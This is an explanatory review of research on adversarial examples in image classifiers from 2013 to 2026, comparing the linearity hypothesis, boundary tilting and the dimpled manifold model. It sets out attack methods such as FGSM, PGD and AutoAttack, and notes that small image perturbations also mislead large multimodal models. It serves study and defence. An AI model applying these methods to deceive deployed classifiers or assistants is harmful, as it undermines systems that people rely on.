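# Rival explanations of adversarial examples, 2013 to 2026

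## What adversarial examples are and what needs explaining

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a small, fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer while people see no relevant change. Usually the input is a photograph that a neural network labels correctly. An attacker shifts its colours by amounts too small to notice, and the network then labels it as something else, often with high confidence. Researchers first described this in neural networks in 2013 and have since offered many explanations, but none is generally accepted. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still call the origins of the phenomenon "mysterious". Newer and larger models are also vulnerable. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, computed small image changes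 on openly available models and found that the altered images also misled GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### A definition with numbers

Given an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that the model's answer for x + δ differs from y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of δ, and ε is the perturbation budget. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ.

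CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so 3,072 values, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The usual L∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Each value is stored as one of 256 brightness levels, so the attacker can raise or lower it by at most eight levels. If every value changes by the full amount, the Euclidean length of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The usual L2 budget for the same images is 0.5. An attacker could spread that evenly, changing each value by a little over two levels, or use it all to change one value by half its range.

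Counting only whole brightness levels, the L∞ budget allows 17 options for a value in the middle of its range. That makes up to 17³⁰⁷², or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, candidate images around a single photograph. One standard network that Salvatore and colleagues examined classified 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but none under attack within this budget.

Norms are a convenient but imperfect measure of how different two images look. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) points out that a change to one corner pixel and the same change across the whole picture have equal L∞ size, though nobody would see them as equal. Researchers set the maximum size small enough that no allowed change should alter the image's true label.

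### How attackers find them

Attackers find adversarial examples by using the gradient of the network's loss, rather than by searching 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and the gradient is how fast the loss rises or falls as each parameter or pixel changes. Training takes the gradient with respect to the network's parameters θ and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker holds θ fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjusts them to raise the loss.

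The simplest version takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which they derived from a theory that networks behave too linearly:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss and ∇ₓ its gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves up or down by the full ε, whichever raises the loss. In their best-known example, an ε of 0.007, about one brightness level, changed the network's answer for a photograph of a panda. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

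Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller step size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from many random points within the budget and found that the runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. They took this as a sign that no attack using gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

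They also used it for defence. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated as it learns, and Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the examples the attack finds. The choice of attack matters a great deal. A network trained on large FGSM perturbations became robust to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD.

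Training with PGD worked better, but it reduced accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a wide network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network was 56.1% accurate against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty steps. Robustness is awkward to measure because the same network's accuracy depends on the attacker's effort.

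### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack may lower it.

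For years those upper bounds were often far too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to PGD itself, because its fixed step size is a guess and the gradient of its usual loss can vanish. Suppose a designer multiplies all of a network's output scores by a large constant. The highest score stays the highest, so the network gives the same answers as before. But the probability of the correct class now rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction in which to change the input and makes the network look more robust than it is.

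Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images the model still classifies correctly. The first two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, and one of them uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth queries the model without using gradients. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and all but two had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

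AutoAttack became the standard measurement on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up with fixed L∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. They exclude models that have zero gradients, give partly random answers, or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because these designs mostly make gradient attacks harder to run without making the model more robust. A claim that some factor improves robustness deserves much more trust if it was tested with AutoAttack rather than FGSM, and most early claims rest on FGSM or a similar attack.

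### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They started from an assumption that most people in computer vision shared, that a network which classifies an image correctly will also classify its immediate surroundings correctly. To test it they picked a wrong label l and looked for the smallest perturbation r that would produce it:

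minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r in its legal range

That problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l, and adjusted the weight in search of a minimal change. The method worked on every network and image they tried. They made AlexNet, the leading image classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich".

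Random changes did much less damage than adversarial ones. On MNIST, an adversarial change of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) cut a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 left the digits barely readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. So the network tolerates large changes in almost all directions but fails on tiny ones in a few.

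"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) presents transfer as its most surprising finding, meaning that an adversarial example made for one model also fools another, separately trained one. In one experiment, two networks were trained on separate halves of the MNIST training set, with no image in common. Examples made for the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the same perturbations were enlarged to a size of 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The direction of the perturbations therefore transferred well, but perturbations just large enough to fool the first network mostly did not fool the second.

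Adversarial examples still transfer unevenly between networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran a basic multi-step attack on ResNet-50 with a generous perturbation limit of 16/255. The resulting images fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, the older network VGG-16 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, 7.5%. One of the better methods in their comparison raised the last two figures to 84.6% and 46.3%.

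A second group arrived at a similar attack from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper posted online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied how an attacker might get a malicious file past a learned detector. They used gradient descent to minimise the detector's suspicion score, projecting the altered file back whenever it moved more than a set distance from the original. In their main experiment, the detector counted keywords in PDF files, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Five to ten additions almost always defeated a linear detector. An attacker who couldn't see the detector and instead trained a substitute on 100 files did only slightly worse. Here the limit on changes was meant to keep the file working as malware, and it didn't matter whether a person would notice the extra keywords.

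Neural networks seemed much more robust in that experiment. Biggio and colleagues explained that the score was nearly flat over large regions, so gradient descent stopped almost immediately. When they added a term that moved the file towards known harmless ones, the attack succeeded against the networks too. Seven years later, Croce and Hein were still finding published defences that looked more robust than they were because the attacks used to test them had failed.

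### Pockets, and the missing mechanism

High accuracy on test images seems to contradict failure on images very close to them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that both could occur if adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that have extremely low probability but are dense, like the rational numbers. A test set would then almost never contain an adversarial example, even though there would be one near virtually every image.

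Tanay and Griffin worked out the comparison using a classifier that should tell positive numbers from negative ones. It gives the right answer for every irrational number and the wrong answer for every rational one. A number drawn at random from the real line is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes any random test. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any number, and the classifier gets each of them wrong. The picture is consistent, but they object that it doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule or what would create the pockets.

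Szegedy and colleagues had only a partial answer. They calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a small difference between two inputs. The eight limits multiply to about 790,000, so tiny changes could grow greatly as they pass through the network. But upper limits don't show that this instability occurs, and the authors say the calculation doesn't explain transfer. Transfer is also where the pockets idea is weakest, because if the pockets were accidents of one network's training, a network trained on other images should have them in other places.

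### What an explanation has to cover

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, drew up a list of phenomena that a good explanation should account for. With the small size of the perturbations stated separately, most of it comes to this:

- Adversarial examples occur in nearly all networks that people train in the standard way.
- The perturbations are tiny, far smaller than the random noise the same networks tolerate.
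- They look like noise. This holds for deep networks on photographs; for a linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, Tanay and Griffin found a visible perturbation that resembles an average 3 minus an average 7.
- They transfer between separately trained models, to the uneven degree described above.
- They resist removal. Of the 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench that Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed, the best has a robust accuracy of 75.28%.
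- Adversarial training makes models easier to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues already noticed more localised weights in 2014. In later work the input gradients of such models tend to follow the outlines of objects, where those of standard models look like static.

Gorton and Lewis also list a 2019 experiment in which networks trained on adversarial examples with wrong labels learned to classify ordinary images. The experiment is best discussed with the theory that prompted it.

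Accounting for these facts is the easiest test for an explanation to pass, because all of them were known by 2019 and a flexible theory can usually be adjusted to fit known facts. Transfer is the most useful fact for choosing between explanations, because it rules out any that depends on the quirks of a single network. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue that none of the older explanations describes a mechanism inside the network's representations that explains why particular perturbations succeed and why they transfer.

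A harder test is whether the explanation predicted any results before they were known. Fitting an explanation to a known result is called accommodation. Gorton and Lewis appeal to this distinction when they argue that a hypothesis earns credit for predicting a surprising result, even if someone later finds another explanation for it.

The remaining test is to change the proposed cause, keep everything else as constant as possible, and see whether robustness changes. Few explanations have been properly tested this way in full-sized networks, often because nobody knows how to adjust the proposed cause directly. Researchers usually make a network robust by adversarial training instead, then check whether the proposed cause has shrunk. This is weaker evidence because adversarial training changes many things about a network at once.

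## The linearity hypothesis

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave too much like linear functions, and that a linear function with thousands of inputs is easy to push from one answer to another. Earlier speculation had attributed adversarial examples to the networks' extreme non-linearity, on the view that only a very contorted function could change its answer so abruptly.

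### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. The total, w·x, is the score, and its sign decides the class. If an attacker adds a perturbation η to the image, the score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The attacker may change each input value by at most ε. The score rises most if the attacker adds ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every value with a negative weight, so η = ε · sign(w). All the products in w·η are then positive, and the score rises by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). This equals εmn for n inputs with a mean absolute weight of m.

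A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values. With m = 0.05 and ε = 8/255, the shift is 0.0314 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.8. In a two-class logistic classifier, which converts the score to a probability, lowering the score by this amount can take it from 2.4 to −2.4. The probability of the originally predicted class then falls from 92% to 8%.

If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the products cancel. The typical shift is εm√n, or about 0.09 if every weight has size 0.05. Each pixel changes by as much as before, but the effect is 55 times smaller. This is a good explanation of why classifiers tolerate noise much larger than an adversarial perturbation.

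Goodfellow and colleagues also concluded that larger images should make a classifier more vulnerable, because the shift grows in proportion to n while the budget ε stays the same.

### Why deep networks might be linear enough

Most parts of a deep network are nearly linear, although the network as a whole isn't. The most common unit, the ReLU, passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. Maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions, and LSTMs, a type of network for sequences, are also designed to be close to linear because that makes them easier to train. Sigmoid units flatten out at both ends, but designers tune them to stay in the nearly straight middle part. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb."

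If a network is nearly linear around an image, the gradient takes the place of w and FGSM gives the worst perturbation. The method is exact for a logistic classifier but approximate for a deep network, where its success depends on how close to linear the loss stays over a distance of ε.

### The evidence of 2014

The main evidence was that the attack worked on every kind of model they tried:

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong answers |
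|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25 on MNIST, eight times the limit now usual for CIFAR-10. They defended this choice by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits.

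"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used as its example of a non-linear model the RBF (radial basis function) network, whose units each respond strongly only to inputs near one point. The network's average confidence was 60.6% on clean digits and 1.2% on the altered digits it misclassified, so the paper called such networks "naturally immune." But the network still misclassified more than half the altered digits, and robust accuracy counts these as errors whatever the confidence. The result better supports a narrower claim, that linear models give confident answers far from their training data. On random noise, a maxout network gave some digit more than 50% probability 98.35% of the time, and the RBF network never did.

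The softmax output, which forces the ten probabilities to sum to one, contributed to that confidence along with linearity. Replacing it with ten independent outputs lowered the 98.35% to 68%. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that linearity and the sum-to-one rule together had a stronger effect than either alone.

The hypothesis also offered an explanation for why the same adversarial example often fools more than one network. A perturbation only has to point roughly along the gradient and be large enough, so adversarial examples should fill broad regions rather than tiny pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by varying ε along a single direction. The network's class scores changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range. They then proposed that networks trained for the same task all resemble the linear classifier trained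 on the same data, so the same directions fool them.

To test that, they made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to the softmax classifier and the RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. The difference fits the hypothesis, but even the RBF network, the least linear model, agreed far more often than the 11% expected from choosing randomly among nine wrong digits. Some of the agreement probably arose simply because some digits look alike, as a 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0. They acknowledged that linearity didn't explain all the shared mistakes.

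### Does the ordinary score grow too?

Tanay and Griffin objected to the first step of the argument. The shift εmn grows with the number of inputs, but so does the ordinary score w·x, provided that weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The ratio between them is what matters, and it stays constant.

They trained one linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and another at 200 × 200, enlarging the images by interpolation and adding some noise. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, and the two perturbations were equally visible.

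For deep networks this objection is only partly right, because the weights' distribution changes as n grows. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out that designers start training with random weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√n, which keeps signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. The ordinary score then stays about the same size, while εmn grows as √n. Dimension therefore does have an effect, but a smaller one than Goodfellow and colleagues had claimed.

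Simon-Gabriel and colleagues confirmed that vulnerability grows with input size in trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Accuracy on clean images didn't depend on size, but vulnerability rose with it, and the gradients grew as √n. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually removed it. A similar effect may explain why Tanay and Griffin saw no growth. They had regularised their classifiers, which keeps weights small, and the resulting weights were closely aligned with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

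For their second objection, Tanay and Griffin built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. They trained it on images of 100 × 100 pixels. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. The classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, which people would also see as halfway between the classes. The example is artificial, but it refutes the claim that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. The formula εmn gives the size of the shift but not the distance between the classes. Tanay and Griffin's own theory starts from that distance and attributes adversarial examples to boundaries that lie close to the data.

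They also doubted that linear classifiers and deep networks fail in the same way, because fooling a linear classifier on MNIST takes a visible perturbation. If they are right, the shallow softmax classifier's 99.9% error rate is weak evidence about how deep networks fail on photographs.

### How linear networks are near an image

The account of transfer assumes that a deep network is close to linear everywhere, although nobody claimed that it is exactly linear. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) tested this assumption on three ImageNet networks in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*. In a linear network, adding a perturbation to an image would change the score by an amount equal to the score of the perturbation alone. They found no relation between the two values. Close to the original image, though, the score changed roughly linearly along the perturbation. They concluded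 that networks are linear only locally, around objects the networks recognise.

Perturbations also transferred less well than on MNIST. Luo and colleagues tested perturbations that were at most slightly visible. Those made for a given network cut its accuracy to between 10% and 20%, while those made for another network cut it only to between 40% and 60% at worst.

A stricter local version holds that an image and its adversarial example lie in the same linear region. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this by drawing a line from each image to its FGSM version and finding, layer by layer, every point on the line where the input to some ReLU crosses zero. Between neighbouring crossings the network is exactly linear. The lines passed through many regions. In one set of normally trained networks, the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36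 times as many regions per unit of length as a random direction, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

This refutes the strict version, but Sotoudeh and Thakur noted that the hypothesis could still hold if neighbouring regions had nearly the same slope. So they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line. The average difference was more than 250%, which they took as further evidence against the hypothesis.

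That second result is weaker evidence against the linearity hypothesis than it looks. FGSM had still changed the network's prediction on the images studied. How much the loss rises along a line depends only on the gradient's component along that line. The gradient of a CIFAR-10 network can change a great deal in some 3,000 other directions without affecting the rise, so a large change in the whole gradient doesn't show that FGSM's linear estimate of its step's effect was wrong.

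Multi-step attacks provide clearer evidence of curvature. PGD, which takes many steps, does much better than single-step FGSM, even against networks trained to resist FGSM. If the loss were linear throughout the budget, one step would find the worst perturbation and PGD could do no better. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the error rate on FGSM examples from ImageNet stays between about 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels. A linear score would shift sixteen times as far at the largest budget as at the smallest, and the error rate should climb towards 100%.

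Networks may also become less linear as they train. *Batch-in-Batch* (2024) tracked two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and found that the multi-step attack's advantage over the single-step attack grew during training.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved the strongest theoretical result in favour of the hypothesis. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* shows that one gradient step is usually enough to change the answer of a two-layer network with random weights. In their setting, the input has length √n, while the output and the gradient are both of size about 1. The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √n, so a step of length about 1 changes the sign of the output. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, that step is roughly one fifty-fifth of the input's length, up to a constant. Bubeck and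 colleagues call the result a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis, but it applies only to untrained networks, so it can't show that training leaves networks nearly linear.

### Changing how linear a network is

Goodfellow and colleagues expected models that were more non-linear to resist adversarial examples, if researchers could train them. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained such networks by adding a penalty that pushed each unit towards the flat part of its range, where small changes in its input have no effect. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, their networks correctly classified between 94% and 98% of FGSM examples without having trained on any.

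The following month Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained similar networks and found that the attack had failed for numerical reasons. For 97.9% of the images, every element of the computed gradient was exactly zero, so FGSM hadn't changed the image. They recomputed the gradients on a copy of the network with gentler sigmoids and applied the resulting perturbations to the original network. Its accuracy under attack fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. They didn't have Nayebi and Ganguli's code and couldn't be certain that the same had happened in that study, but the earlier result no longer supported the hypothesis.

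Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, went in the other direction and made networks more linear. They measured the largest error that a linear approximation of the loss makes within the budget:

γ = maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x) |

Networks trained against one or two steps of PGD had a γ of around 10 and 0% accuracy under the strongest attack. Those trained against four or more steps had a γ of around 0.1 and about 46% accuracy. Training against weak attacks had made the first group's loss so sharply curved that the gradient was no longer useful for finding adversarial examples, although they still existed.

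Qin and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty on γ and on the slope term |δ·∇ₓL(x)|. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, robust accuracy was 52.81%, versus 49.79% for adversarial training of the same architecture. On ImageNet, at 4/255, it was 47.0% versus 39.7%, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. These results were among the best of 2019, but later models have far surpassed them. *Enforcing Linearity in DNN succours Robustness and Adversarial Image Generation* (2019) reported a similar benefit against PGD on three small-image datasets. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that robustly trained networks had up to five times fewer linear regions along the lines they examined.

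So the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and would be safer if they were less so, is wrong. The formula εmn already suggests why. A linear score with small weights barely moves under attack, so the danger lies in steepness. Qin and colleagues prove a bound that separates the two:

| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ |δ·∇ₓL(x)| + γ

An attacker can exploit either the slope or the curvature of the loss, so a robust network needs both to be small. The experiments don't fully separate these causes, because with the usual loss functions a small γ also limits the slope.

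Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability followed the average size of the gradient almost perfectly across CIFAR-10 networks trained in several ways. Penalising large gradients gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as training with PGD. But they limited perturbations to 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255, and a linear approximation works better over such a short distance.

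A more modest version of the hypothesis survives, in which an ordinary network's loss near an image is steep and linear enough for thousands of tiny aligned changes to add up to a wrong answer. Gorton and Lewis make a similar argument about the inside of the network, where superposition lets small activations along many linear feature directions add up. But the modest version doesn't explain why training makes the loss steep in directions that people can't see, or why separately trained networks share so many of these directions.

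### Why a working attack counted as evidence

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the success of an attack requiring so little computation "serves as evidence in favor of our interpretation". That was reasonable in 2014. The main alternative was that adversarial examples lie in tiny, scattered pockets, which one crude step should rarely hit, so the success of FGSM was strong evidence against it.

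It is much weaker evidence for linearity over later explanations, most of which also allow the gradient to lead towards a wrong answer. A single step also works on a curved loss if the loss rises far enough over that step. By the definition of γ, the actual rise is at least the gradient's predicted rise minus γ, so a steep slope can offset considerable curvature.

Researchers still treated FGSM as support for the linearity hypothesis. The 2018 survey says that the attack "substantiated" the hypothesis, and *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) calls it "the most accepted theory". Sotoudeh and Thakur attributed the hypothesis's popularity to the attack's effectiveness. FGSM also made adversarial training computationally practical, and people who adopted it found the theory in the same paper.

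*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) made a similar argument, this time with direct measurements. AutoAttack aims its targeted attacks at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. In a linear classifier, the easiest class to reach is the one with the smallest score gap divided by how fast the gap closes, and that class may rank far down the list by score. MALT computes this ratio for the 100 highest-scoring classes and targets the nine with the lowest. On robust ImageNet networks, it succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, plus a few more, and ran about five times faster.

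Melamed and colleagues also compared the networks' outputs with a linear approximation on the way to an adversarial example. The outputs stayed close to the approximation, although the gradient drifted further from its starting value with distance. But they tested only robust networks, and robust training tends to make networks more linear. The 2014 hypothesis was about ordinary networks, which may well be more curved.

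## Decision boundaries that run close to the data

Tanay and Griffin's alternative to the linearity hypothesis starts from the position of the decision boundary, the surface in input space where a classifier's answer changes from one class to another. An image has thousands of pixel values, but in a photograph these depend heavily on each other, so real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows. In CIFAR-10, for example, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023, *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*). Researchers usually picture real images as lying on or near a data manifold, a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images.

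The training loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training images. If the images hardly vary in some direction, the boundary can tilt far toward that direction without changing how the network classifies them, and it may end up very close to every image.

### A tilted line in two dimensions

Suppose each input has two values, x and y, and y is zero throughout the data. One class has x between −2 and −1, and the other has x between 1 and 2. The vertical line x = 0 separates the classes, and every data point is at least 1 unit from it.

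Now tilt the line about the origin by an angle θ. The boundary becomes

x cos θ + y sin θ = 0

For a data point, the left-hand side is just x cos θ, which has the same sign as x for any tilt below 90°. The classifier therefore still makes no mistakes. But a data point's distance from the boundary is now |x| cos θ, which for the point at x = 1 gives:

| Tilt θ | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
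| 0° | 1 |
| 60° | 0.5 |
| 80° | 0.17 |
| 89° | 0.017 |
| 89.9° | 0.0017 |

The shortest path meets the boundary at a right angle, so at a tilt of 89° the path runs almost parallel to the y axis, along which the data never vary. An attacker who could only move the point along the x axis would still have to cover the full distance of 1.

In two dimensions, random noise would often cross such a boundary too, but in thousands of dimensions it rarely would, because very little of a random change points directly toward the boundary.

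### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin measured the strength of adversarial examples by reflecting one class through the boundary. Let i and j be the mean images of the two classes, and m(i) the mirror image of i on the other side. The strength is

s = arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖ )

If the reflection of one mean lands on the other, s is zero. As the boundary gets closer to i, the denominator shrinks and s approaches 90°. When the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means, s is the angle between the classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer mean. In the example above, s equals θ.

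Real data vary at least a little in most directions, so tilting the boundary usually reduces accuracy, though the loss can be tiny. Tanay and Griffin took normally distributed data with a million times less variance in one direction than in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the answer for only 0.2% of the data, while the typical distance to the boundary shrinks to about a sixth of what it was.

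They then sorted the adversarial examples of linear classifiers by what the tilt achieves:

- **Type 0** affects the nearest-centroid classifier, which has no tilt.
- **Type 1** affects classifiers that tilt no further than the angle giving the lowest possible error rate. The vulnerability is the price of better accuracy.
- **Type 2** affects classifiers that tilt beyond that angle. Some other linear classifier would be at least as accurate and have weaker adversarial examples.

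They attributed type 2 to overfitting and tested this by varying the amount of regularisation. They trained support vector machines, linear classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible gap, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The tilt was about 4° with the strongest regularisation and about 83° with the weakest. Test error was lowest at intermediate settings. At the three weakest settings, the classifier overfitted the training digits and its weights began to look like random noise.

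The same thing happened when Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their half-noise, half-plain images with images of pure noise. A regularised classifier tilted by 3°, while an unregularised one fitted every noisy image, tilted by 87°, and had barely visible, noise-like adversarial perturbations. This is good causal evidence for linear classifiers, because Tanay and Griffin changed only the regularisation.

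For deep networks, they only hypothesised that adversarial examples are also of type 2. If so, suitable regularisation should make a network robust without any loss of accuracy, which existing models are far from achieving.

Tanay and Griffin gave a reason why ordinary regularisation might fail. Penalising large weights worked only when the classifier operated directly on pixels. When they first rescaled the data to have equal variance in every direction, the classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but a change of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. The later layers of a deep network also operate on transformed features, so the same could happen there.

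Their support vector machines never tilted in directions where the digits had no variance. The weights of a support vector machine are a weighted sum of training images, so they can't point in a direction that no training image has. A neural network's weights can point in such directions because they start out random.

### What random starting weights leave behind

Melamed and colleagues analysed this effect in a two-layer network,

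N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(wᵢ·x, 0)

where the sum runs over m hidden units and training changes only the weights wᵢ. They assumed that all training data lie in a flat subspace P, which leaves ℓ of the d input dimensions unused. Each step of gradient descent changes wᵢ by a weighted sum of training inputs, and all of these lie in P. The part of wᵢ outside P therefore keeps its random starting value however long training lasts. It has no effect on the training data, but it matters as soon as an attacker moves an input out of P.

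Their first theorem gives a minimum for the slope in those directions. If a of the m units are active at an input, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) the part of the gradient outside P has length at least

√( aℓ / 2md )

Suppose CIFAR-10 images lay exactly in the 216 directions mentioned above, so that ℓ = 2,856, and half the units were active. The minimum slope would then be about 0.48. If the slope stayed at that value, an output of 2.4 would reach zero over a distance of about 5. By comparison, an input with 3,072 values of typical size 1 has length 55.

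A large gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because the slope might change. A further theorem constructs one by adding up the leftover parts of the weights, with suitable signs, into a single direction that changes the answer for many inputs. But the proof requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d). With the CIFAR-10 figures used here, this allows at most eight hidden units, so the theorem is of little use for networks of practical size.

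The proposed cause is easy to manipulate. Melamed and colleagues showed that starting training with smaller weights, or penalizing large ones, can make the network more robust to perturbations outside P. Their experiments suggest that this may also hold for deeper networks.

This mechanism does not easily explain why adversarial examples often transfer between networks. Two networks with different random starting weights have unrelated leftover weights, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If leftover weights were the main cause, an adversarial example for one network would rarely fool another.

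### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, described how the boundary might come to lie so close to the data. In their model, the boundary starts in a random position and training moves it in two phases. In the quick "clinging" phase, correcting misclassified images pulls the boundary towards the manifold until the two are almost parallel. A slower phase then forms shallow dimples in the boundary, which put it just below the images of one class and just above those of the other.

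"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" (2021) argues that networks learn a decision boundary that runs along the manifold of natural images, with shallow dimples that leave each class on its own side. It argues that this shape is easier to learn than a wall cutting through the manifold between the classes. The network's output can change steeply in the direction perpendicular to the manifold, so a very shallow dimple is enough to give a confident answer. An attacker can exploit the same steepness by moving an image a tiny distance across the boundary.

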